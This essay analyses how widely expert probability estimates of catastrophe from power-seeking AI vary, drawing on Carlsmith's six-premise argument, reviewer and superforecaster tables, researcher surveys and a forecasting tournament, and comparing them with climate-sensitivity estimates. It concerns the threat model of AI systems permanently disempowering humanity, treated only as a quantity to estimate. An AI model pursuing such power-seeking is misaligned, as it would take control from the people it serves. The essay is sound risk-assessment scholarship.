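- Disempowerment, 40%: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
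- Catastrophe, 95%: the loss of power destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 had raised it above 10%. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%. Even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. If one person's answer can vary tenfold on the same evidence, we should expect at least some tenfold gaps between people who agree about almost everything.

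Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects the reviews that twelve of them agreed to publish in that format. Two of the twelve reviewers are anonymous: a software engineer on an AI research team (A) and an academic computer scientist (B). The table also includes 21 superforecasters, who later estimated the same premises.

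| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damaging failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
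| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous A | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous B | above 99% | 50% | – | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
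| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters, median working alone | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters, median after discussion | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument, so the last figure, 95%, covers everything from damaging failures to catastrophe.

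The totals run from 0.00002% to above 77%, a factor of nearly four million. The interquartile range is much narrower, from about 0.45% to 21%, but still covers a factor of 47, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. The worked example with r = 0.3 would give a factor of about 14.

### Comparing the reviewers with the model

Nine reviewers gave a separate number for all six premises. One, the philosopher David Thorstad, gave such low answers to two premises that no bell curve fits the group. For the other eight, the typical standard deviation for a premise is 0.46 in log probability, close to the 0.5 in the worked example. If reviewers' answers to different premises were uncorrelated, the log of the product would have a standard deviation of about 1.13, but it is actually 1.62. On a bell curve, the middle 90% of people would span a factor of about 40 in the uncorrelated case and about 200 with the actual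 figure.

An r of about 0.2 accounts for the difference. This isn't an independent test of the formula, because r was calculated from the same people and some value of r will always make the formula fit them. The reviews give rough values of s and r for people who have studied the argument closely. Eight people are too few to determine r precisely, and its true value could be near zero.

Differences in general outlook are easy to see in the table. Daniel Kokotajlo's numbers are higher than Carlsmith's for every premise, while Ben Garfinkel's are lower for every premise except incentives, where they match. Some correlations probably come from specific beliefs rather than temperament. For instance, a person who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly has reason to think both that alignment will be hard and that people will have little time to correct a failure. Not everyone's answers were consistently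 high or low. Anonymous A gave 90% for timelines and for disempowerment but only 10% for damaging failures, and so ended up close to the middle of the group.

Adding Thorstad raises the standard deviation of the log of the product from 1.62 to 4.15. Thorstad put timelines at 75%, higher than Carlsmith, and agreed that permanent disempowerment would almost certainly be a catastrophe. Nearly all the increase comes from two of Thorstad's estimates, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. We should expect a long lower tail like this because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. As a result, the standard deviation of the logs can depend mostly on whether a panel includes one strong sceptic.

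Some of the disagreement was about what the premises meant rather than about the future. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the reviewers' questionnaire, described the task as assigning rough probabilities to loosely defined claims. Garfinkel responded that "permanent disempowerment" was hard to pin down, and asked whether it would include a world run by computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith replied that this depended on whether the emulations counted as human and on how deliberate the transition had been. With six loosely worded premises in the chain, reviewers could interpret the claim differently at each step.

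### How independent the estimates were

Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers rather than sampling them at random. An academic economist's review is missing from the collection because its author declined to make it public in the same form. The reviewers include well-known pessimists and sceptics. Inviting people because their views differ would widen the range of estimates, so the gap between Soares's and Thorstad's partly reflects Open Philanthropy's choice of reviewers.

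The reviewers' estimates were also not fully independent. The questionnaire asked them to read the whole report, including Carlsmith's own probabilities, before they answered, and offered them an email exchange or a call with him. Carlsmith thanks Garfinkel and Soares for comments on earlier drafts, and Garfinkel noted that earlier drafts and conversations with Carlsmith had already covered many of the report's points. Three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's six numbers are identical to Carlsmith's, which may reflect agreement or anchoring on the published figures. Kokotajlo said he gave some weight to the views of other pessimists. These influences would tend to pull estimates together, so they are a poor explanation for such a wide range.

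The superforecasters came closer to working alone. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, for reviews of the report. The 21 forecasters, ten of whom had expertise in AI, made their initial estimates in isolation in 2022. But they too had read Carlsmith's numbers, and the first reviews had been public since December 2021.

Eighteen gave a single number for the total. Their median was about 0.3%, roughly a tenth of the median for the written reviews. Their interquartile range ran from 0.1% to 5%, a factor of 50, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude. The written reviews had almost the same spread, even though the two groups were recruited in quite different ways.

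However, the superforecasters' spread had a different structure. Nineteen of them gave six answers above zero. The typical standard deviation of a step was about 1.6 in log probability, more than three times the figure for the eight reviewers. If the answers were uncorrelated, the product would have a standard deviation of 3.87. The actual figure was 4.12, which implies a correlation between answers (r) of only about 0.03. A few tiny answers produced much of the spread. One superforecaster put damaging failures at 0.001%, and the damaging-failures premise alone accounts for about half of the variation across steps. So estimates can spread widely even without a general outlook that affects every answer, if people disagree strongly enough about one or two steps.

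After discussion, the superforecasters' medians were higher than Carlsmith's for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, but far lower for damaging failures, disempowerment and catastrophe. Whether the outcome counts as a catastrophe is partly a question of values, since a person could accept every factual premise and still think that a future run by AI might be good.

### Whether long chains bias the answer downwards

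The most common objection to this method is that it makes almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

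Yudkowsky gives several reasons such estimates come out too low. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier stages happened. If Trump wins four stages, something was wrong with the picture of the race that made each stage seem uncertain. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, which matters more as the chain gets longer. If six steps are each 95% likely, the product is 74%, but a cautious person who says 80% each time gets 26%.

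*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises this objection even against its own total of 77%, which Soares thinks is probably too low. Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He concedes that his report's total is a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and suggests adding a percentage point or two. He also notes that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. His three-premise version gives about 5% as well, but this is a weak check, because by then he was used to the original numbers.

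Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate that cryonics would work Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that those probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. That seems right, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen and one surprising nomination can't show that the method is biased. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing alternative routes to an outcome, rather than the steps it requires, has the same weakness. Six independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each give a total of 26%. Someone who dislikes extreme answers and says 20% for each will arrive at 74%. Whether caution about extreme numbers pushes an estimate up or down depends on whether the argument lists requirements or routes.

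One superforecaster gave 5% for disempowerment, 6% for catastrophe and 5% for the total, but the product of that person's six answers is 0.007%. Another gave a total of 15% when the product was 0.4%. These two may have answered the later questions without assuming that the earlier premises were true. If so, multiplying their answers counts the same doubts several times. For most of the other superforecasters, the stated total was close to the product.

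A bias that lowered everyone's estimate by the same factor would not change the spread in log probability. It would widen the spread only if people corrected for it by different amounts. Kokotajlo, who worried about this problem, gave a total of 65% although his six answers multiply to 44%. That correction is small compared with the gaps between reviewers, so the concern about bias is much more relevant to whether the estimates are too low than to why they differ.

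Which outcome the chain leads to matters more. According to Carlsmith's summary of the reviews, Soares thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right. On that view, the model applies to the chance of survival. Two people who put survival at 0.5% and 5% would then differ by a factor of ten, although their estimates of catastrophe would be 99.5% and 95%.

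## How widely AI catastrophe estimates are spread

Open Philanthropy's reviewers and superforecasters were small groups who worked through a long argument. Other researchers have asked larger groups a single question about AI catastrophe, and the answers depend heavily on the group.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees for the probability that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25%, the mean 34.1% and the standard deviation 24.2 percentage points. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more.

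Different expectations about the pace of AI explain little of this spread. The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Attendees who named earlier years tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the dates account for about 6% of the variance. The median answer was 2033, and two attendees who both gave that year could still put the risk at 14% and 50%.

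### Summit attendees compared with AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a much larger survey from October 2023. Its organisers invited about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They kept the invitation vague about the topic, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

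| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation, points | Width of middle half, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 | 19 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 | 29 |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 |

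People mostly give round numbers, so the widths in the last column suggest that the middle half of the answers ran from about 1% to 20% for the general wording, 1% to 30% for the wording about control, and 0.1% to 20% for the wording with a time limit. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) recalculated the spread for the general wording and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

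The summit attendees' estimates have about the same standard deviation as the AI researchers' in percentage points, but they are much less spread out in log-odds.

| | Summit attendees, 2026 | AI researchers, 2023, general wording |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 5% |
| Standard deviation, percentage points | 24.2 | 23.0 |
| Middle half of answers | 14% to 50% | about 1% to 20% |
| Width of middle half, percentage points | 36 | 19 |
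| Width of middle half, orders of magnitude | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Width of middle half, log-odds | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Most of the researchers' standard deviation comes from a minority of high answers. Their mean is 16.2%, so an answer of 70% adds about twelve times as much to the variance as an answer of 1%. Changing the 1% answer to 0.001% would barely move the standard deviation, although the estimate would fall by a factor of a thousand. The summit group's standard deviation conceals no such low answers, because the group's lowest answer is 5%, which equals the researchers' median.

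Greater concern about AI would not by itself make the summit group's estimates narrower in log-odds. If the attendees differed from the researchers only in having seen shared evidence that multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, that factor would have to be 6.3 to raise the median from 5% to 25%. It would also move the middle half of the researchers' answers to about 6% to 61%, far wider than the attendees' 14% to 50%. Something else must have narrowed the range, and an obvious candidate is that people who think the risk is negligible seldom go to such a meeting.

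Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in spread between the groups. The difference is 1.4 in log-odds, while the sampling error in the width of the middle half is roughly 0.3 with 59 answers. The time limit in the summit question doesn't explain it either, because researchers who answered the 100-year version were even more spread out in log-odds, at about 5.5. That figure depends heavily on whether the person a quarter of the way up the list wrote 0.1% or 1%, but the summit group is narrower in both cases. The two surveys were more than two years apart, though, and AI researchers' estimates may have moved closer together since 2023.

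Specialists in AI risk already disagreed widely in 2021. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. The answers included 2% and 96%, which are 7.1 apart in log-odds, compared with 5.9 for the extremes at the 2026 summit. A related question, on the harm from doing too little technical safety research, had a median answer of 20%.

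Median estimates from groups outside the specialist community fall well above and well below these. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talk, with a median between 40% and 60%. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

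### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A survey doesn't show whether people would keep their views after hearing from those who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, in a tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The participants received background material, including earlier expert estimates where these existed, so they gave even their first answers with some knowledge of other people's. They wrote out their reasons and then debated in groups that mixed superforecasters with specialists. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

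The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. The table shows each group's median probability that AI will cause human extinction by a given year.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| College graduates | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

As the forecast date gets later, the gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates shrinks as a ratio but grows in percentage points. The experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The difference between the medians rises from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

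Differences within each group were larger than the differences between medians. In 2026 titotal reanalysed the individual answers on a logarithmic scale. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was a hundred billion times the lowest (11 orders of magnitude). That range depends on two people out of 88, so it exaggerates the typical disagreement. But titotal also found that the interquartile range was generally an order of magnitude or more in every group. For 2100, most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. For 2030, the experts' estimates covered about ten orders of magnitude.

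The tournament's 15 specialists in general existential risk were the most closely grouped on 2100, with answers that varied by only one or two orders of magnitude. This matches the narrow range at the 2026 summit. However, they disagreed enormously about 2030.

Estimates of extinction from nuclear war were somewhat less spread out than those for AI. Superforecasters' answers for 2100 clustered around one in a thousand, though one person answered one in a trillion. The 14 nuclear experts instead disagreed slightly more about nuclear war than about AI, but in such a small group one or two unusual answers could reverse that result. Because extinction by nuclear war is also unprecedented, the difference in spread is modest evidence that AI estimates involve extra sources of disagreement, such as whether the dangerous technology will exist at all by the date in question.

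Debate barely narrowed the gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views, even though participants were offered money for persuading others. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Private evidence should lose most of its effect once people share it, so the failure to converge points to different priors, different judgements about how much weight the shared evidence deserves, or distrust of the other side's reasoning.

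The forecasting record so far does little to settle such a dispute. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. It reached that level in July 2025. Specialists did worse than superforecasters on some other questions, such as the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the true figure was $7.50.

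Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with tournament participants' estimates of long-run risk, for AI or for any other threat. Discarding the worst forecasters' estimates would therefore leave about the same spread. But among the college graduates, the more accurate forecasters tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Even a strong correlation among the experts would have been hard to interpret, because the 38 questions covered only the first few years, and many concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

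### How much of the spread is measurement error

Some of the spread comes from people reading the question differently, as the summit attendees' comments show. One attendee would not count humanity as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans around. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that it might not be bad. A third asked how much control most of us have over our own lives even now.

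Researchers in the 2023 survey were randomly assigned different wordings of the question. Some were asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and others were asked how likely a failure to control AI was to cause it. The second possibility is included in the first, so it cannot be more probable. But the researchers who were asked about it gave higher answers, with a mean of 19.4% compared with 16.2%. The 2022 survey showed the same reversal. Describing a specific mechanism seems to make the outcome easier to imagine.

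The organisers also asked every respondent to assume that human-level AI will exist and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%. We would expect higher answers than before, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment and the assumption removes one reason for optimism. Perhaps the answers were low because respondents were dividing the 100% among four other outcomes as well.

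Survey results for specialists also depend on how the survey is designed and who takes it. At about the time of Bensinger's survey, another team asked 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations about existential catastrophe from AI. Their question included deliberate misuse, which Bensinger's did not, yet the median was 10%, compared with 30% in his survey. Bensinger let people write any number, while the other team offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. People from Bensinger's own institute, who gave very high estimates, made up 19% of those who named an employer in his survey and 2% in the other. The gap between 10% and 30% is 1.35 in log-odds, about three quarters of the width of the summit group's middle half.

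People's answers also vary from day to day. Carlsmith's estimate moved between 1% and 10% with mood, a range of 2.4 in log-odds. If that range covers 90% of one person's answers on different days, and Carlsmith is typical, day-to-day variation has a standard deviation of about 0.73. If half of each group also reads the question broadly and half narrowly, and the broad reading adds 1 to a person's log-odds (the difference between 12% and 27%), the different readings contribute a standard deviation of 0.5. Together, the two sources give a variance of 0.78.

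If each group's answers follow a bell curve, the range of the middle half implies a total variance of about 1.8 for the summit attendees and 5.7 for the AI researchers. The two errors would account for roughly 40% of the variance among the attendees and 14% among the researchers. Without them, the standard deviations would be about 1.0 and 2.2. The sizes of the errors are guesses based on one person's report and an invented difference in reading, but the results suggest that ordinary noise cannot explain most of the spread among AI researchers, and that the summit attendees' underlying beliefs are closer together than their answers.

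Rounding and answers of zero mostly affect the bottom of the scale. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million will probably write 0% or 1% when asked for a percentage. Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and points out that this would leave the median unchanged. But it could greatly change the logarithmic spread. If the researchers' middle half really started at 0.01% instead of 1%, its width in log-odds would rise from 3.2 to 7.8, and the recorded answers would be understating the disagreement.

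*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that seven of 163 participants in the tournament gave exactly zero for extinction from AI by 2100, and ten of 161 did so for nuclear war. The standard deviation of the logarithms can depend mainly on how an analyst treats such zeros. Suppose the other 156 answers on AI were centred on 0.5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Replacing each zero with one in a million would raise the standard deviation to about 1.6. Replacing each with one in a quadrillion, the value titotal used to plot them, would double it to 3.0.

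The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it changed how it asked the public. In the original report on the tournament, the college graduates put human extinction by 2100 at 5% and extinction caused by AI at 2%. The institute then gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin toss, the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes a US president, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, both drops of almost six orders of magnitude.

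If experts' answers changed this easily, the format of the question would matter more than all the differences between experts. But the institute changed two things at once, so the lower answers might have come from using odds or from seeing examples of very rare events. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader proposed a test to separate these causes. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, and another would see odds with only everyday examples such as dice and shared birthdays. Without such a test, we cannot tell which format brings answers closer to what people believe, or whether they had any stable belief to report.

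Grace gives several reasons to think the AI researchers' answers don't have the same problem. A person who means 0.0001% has no reason to write 5%, and many researchers gave 10% or 50%, which are even harder to read as attempts at a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably met other small probabilities along the way, gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who already worry about AI risk may think about it more. Her first reason is more persuasive, but it applies only to the middle and top of the distribution.

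### From wide spread to unreliability

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using these probabilities in policy combines four claims:

- Nobody has a sound method for calculating the probability of such an unprecedented event.
- Nobody can show that they are skilled at this kind of forecast.
- The resulting estimates differ by orders of magnitude.
- A government needs stronger grounds for restricting people than a belief that reasonable people can reject.

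The lack of a method is hard to dispute. Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to leave a technology alone also relies on a view of its dangers, and the guesses of many informed people may be better than the unspoken guess of one official. However, AI Impacts doesn't claim much precision for the survey, and says the estimates should often prompt closer study instead of action based on the exact numbers. Even rough answers can correct a factual error, such as the belief that no AI researcher takes extinction seriously. In the 2023 survey, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a probability of at least 10%.

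The tournament's results so far support the claim about skill, since accuracy on short-term questions was not associated with any particular view of long-term risk. On the 38 resolved questions, the median of all forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation, but taking a median cannot remove a mistake that all the forecasters share. The average also depends on how we combine the answers. For the AI researchers, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. Averaging their log-odds instead would give zero, because a handful of them answered zero. A policymaker who asks what experts think on average must choose among these numbers without guidance from the survey.

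The wide spread of estimates adds little to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that when answers differ this much, few of them can be close to the truth, which is a reason not to rely on any one expert. But the estimates could still contain information, because careful people with different priors would also be far apart. Even if the experts agreed closely, their estimates would still lack a method or track record.

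How much the spread matters for policy depends on the policy's cost. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of catastrophe. If it costs 0.01% of what a catastrophe would destroy, it is worth taking whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.02%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the tournament, at 0.38% and 3%, would both support it. If it costs 1%, the threshold rises to 2%. The median expert and all the summit attendees would support it, but the median superforecaster and at least a quarter of the AI researchers would oppose it. If it costs 10%, the threshold is 20%, and even the attendees would be divided.

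Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this arithmetic. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and object mainly to ones with large downsides, such as restrictions on AI development, for which the disagreement does matter. Their claim about legitimacy also doesn't depend on any calculation, since it concerns what a state owes to citizens who reject its estimate. But people exposed to a danger can make the same complaint about a government that does nothing because of a low estimate that they reasonably reject. *The Economics of p(doom)* avoids choosing between the estimates by considering how large a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for the faster economic growth that AI might bring. Experts then only have to judge whether the risk is above or below that limit, and they can agree on this even if their estimates are orders of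 magnitude apart.

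## Expert estimates of climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. Climate scientists have long tried to estimate it, but nobody has been able to observe it, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled and the climate could take thousands of years to settle after it does. Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, call estimating it a huge extrapolation, because any likely value implies temperatures far above those in the recent historical record.

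However, physics and past climates limit the possible answers. Doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by only about 1°C on its own, and feedbacks add the rest of the warming (Hausfather, 2018, *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*). For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. In testimony to the US Congress, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (1997, *Climate Change*) checked possible sensitivities against the last ice age, which was about 5 to 7°C colder than today. He reasoned that if sensitivity were 10°C, the ice age should have been colder than it was, and if it were 0.5°C or less, scientists would need some unknown mechanism to explain the cold.

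Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe like this. Climate sensitivity also doesn't depend on future human decisions, although carbon dioxide emissions do. We should therefore expect climate scientists to agree more closely than AI experts, so the spread of climate sensitivity estimates is a rough minimum for the spread to expect in estimates of AI catastrophe.

### Estimates from separate interviews

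The most careful estimates come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft review for the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), describes the usual method. Interviewers visit scientists separately and begin by agreeing with them on what the quantity means. Next they ask for the highest and lowest plausible values, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. If the scientist can explain how the truth might lie outside those limits, the interviewer suggests widening them. Researchers normally publish the participants' names without linking them to answers, which reduces pressure from colleagues.

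Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 climate scientists for a 1995 study. All but one gave broadly similar estimates of climate sensitivity, according to CCSP, but they differed far more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the poles and the equator.

Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 experts face to face for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*. Assuming a moderate increase in greenhouse heating by 2050, the experts gave median forecasts of 0.8°C to 1.8°C of warming since 2000. Each expert also gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the actual warming, and some of these ranges did not overlap.

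The experts' probabilities for an extreme outcome are easier to compare with a probability of catastrophe than their forecasts in degrees are. At the time, the "likely" range for sensitivity given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, ended at 4.5°C. Zickfeld and colleagues took this to mean a 17% chance of a higher value. Ten of the 14 experts gave a probability above 17%. If none of the ten thought a value above 4.5°C more likely than not, their answers lay between 17% and 50%, an interval 1.6 wide in log-odds. If so, more than two thirds of the climate experts fit into a narrower interval than the middle half of either AI group, which was 3.2 wide for the researchers in the 2023 survey and 1.8 wide for the 2026 summit attendees.

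Experts who agree on a best estimate of climate sensitivity can still disagree about the extremes. Suppose two scientists both have a best estimate of 3°C, but their uncertainty follows bell curves with standard deviations of 0.75°C and 1.5°C. The more confident scientist gives a 2.3% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C, and the other gives 16%. These probabilities differ by a factor of seven, or 2.1 in log-odds.

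Some experts may not have a definite probability for the extremes. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013) tested this with bets in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* For example, a scientist who thinks sensitivity is equally likely to be above or below 3°C should be indifferent between winning $50 if it is above 3°C and winning $50 if a red ball is drawn from an urn of 50 red and 50 blue balls. Five of the 29 experts made choices about climate sensitivity that no single set of probabilities could explain. These experts also tended to avoid unknown odds in a standard urn test, and the link was clearest for bets on very high sensitivity. Five experts are thin evidence, but the result suggests that some of the spread in estimates of extreme outcomes comes from asking people for a precise number they do not have.

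Larger surveys of climate scientists found much wider disagreement. In *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change*, Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione (1992) asked for the probability that warming over the next century would fall within the IPCC's range of 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade. The 115 answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with a mean of 59%. Among the 89 people whom Stewart and colleagues sorted into three main groups, the standard deviation was about 25 percentage points, slightly more than among AI researchers in 2023 or summit attendees in 2026.

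This comparison probably makes the climate scientists look more divided than they were. Fewer than a tenth of the users who read the survey notice on a computer network chose to answer it. The question was also ambiguous. The IPCC's range assumed that emissions would continue as usual, but the survey asked what would "actually" happen, so a scientist who trusted the IPCC's physics but expected governments to cut emissions could give a low answer. Many answers were also near 50%, where differences in percentage points exaggerate disagreement.

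### How reasonable choices separate analysts

*Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) identifies three decisions on which careful analysts can differ: which evidence to use, which model to interpret it with, and which prior to start from. Its main example is the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago.

In the simplest model, a planet that has finished warming or cooling again loses as much energy as it receives. Let F be the reduction in heating that caused the ice age, in watts per square metre, and T the resulting cooling in degrees. F/T then measures how strongly the planet resists a change in temperature. Doubled carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so

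sensitivity = 4 / (F/T)

Marvel and Webb took two sets of values for F and T from studies published in 2020. A large assessment of climate sensitivity, led by Steven Sherwood and with contributions from both Marvel and Webb, had central values of 8.43 watts and 5°C, which give a sensitivity of 2.4°C. A temperature reconstruction by Jessica Tierney and colleagues used 6.8 watts and 6.1°C, which give 3.6°C. Replacing either F or T alone in the first set with the value from the second raises the sensitivity to about 2.9°C, so each accounts for roughly half of the gap.

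Including the uncertainty in these inputs, Marvel and Webb obtain a 90% range of 1.17 to 3.69°C from the first set and 2.61 to 4.72°C from the second. If the logarithm of sensitivity follows a bell curve in both cases, the chance of a value above 4.5°C is about 1% with the first set and 8% with the second. The choice of inputs therefore changes this probability by a factor of about six. Marvel and Webb warn that the two studies are not equally authoritative, because the assessment weighed many sources, whereas the reconstruction relied on a single climate model and may be overconfident and too cold.

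The analyst must also decide whether the ice-age planet responded to heating as today's planet does. Many researchers think that feedbacks depend on how warm the climate already is. Marvel and Webb represent this with a number α, which is zero if temperature makes no difference. The planet's resistance to warming today is then F/T − αT/2 instead of F/T. Central values give these sensitivities:

| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
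|---|---|---|---|
| The assessment's inputs | 2.4°C | 2.8°C | 3.4°C |
| The reconstruction's inputs | 3.6°C | 4.9°C | 7.9°C |

The ice-age data cannot determine which column is right, because they give one equation with two unknowns, so the analyst needs a prior for α. The 2020 assessment used a bell curve centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts all three columns well within its plausible range. Treating every value of α as equally likely is less neutral than it sounds, because it gives considerable weight to results that few scientists would believe, including a climate too unstable to settle at any temperature.

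Modern temperature records do little to settle the matter. Marvel and Webb combined them with the ice-age evidence. With the assessment's inputs, the model with a variable response fitted 1.33 times as well as the simple one, but with the reconstruction's inputs it fitted 0.93 times as well. Researchers using modern records must also choose whether to allow for the oceans not having warmed in the pattern that scientists expect in the long run. Allowing for this raises the most likely sensitivity from about 2.6°C to 4.0°C.

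Marvel and Webb show how evidence can bring experts together. Two imaginary experts begin with different but open-minded priors, and they nearly agree after seeing all the evidence in the 2020 assessment. A third starts out almost certain that the planet strongly resists warming, which implies a sensitivity of about 1.3°C, and the evidence hardly changes this expert's view. Marvel and Webb would give every expert equal weight at first, then reduce the weight of those whose priors predicted the evidence badly, so the third would end up with little influence. Nobody can yet do the same for AI risk, because there is no comparable evidence.

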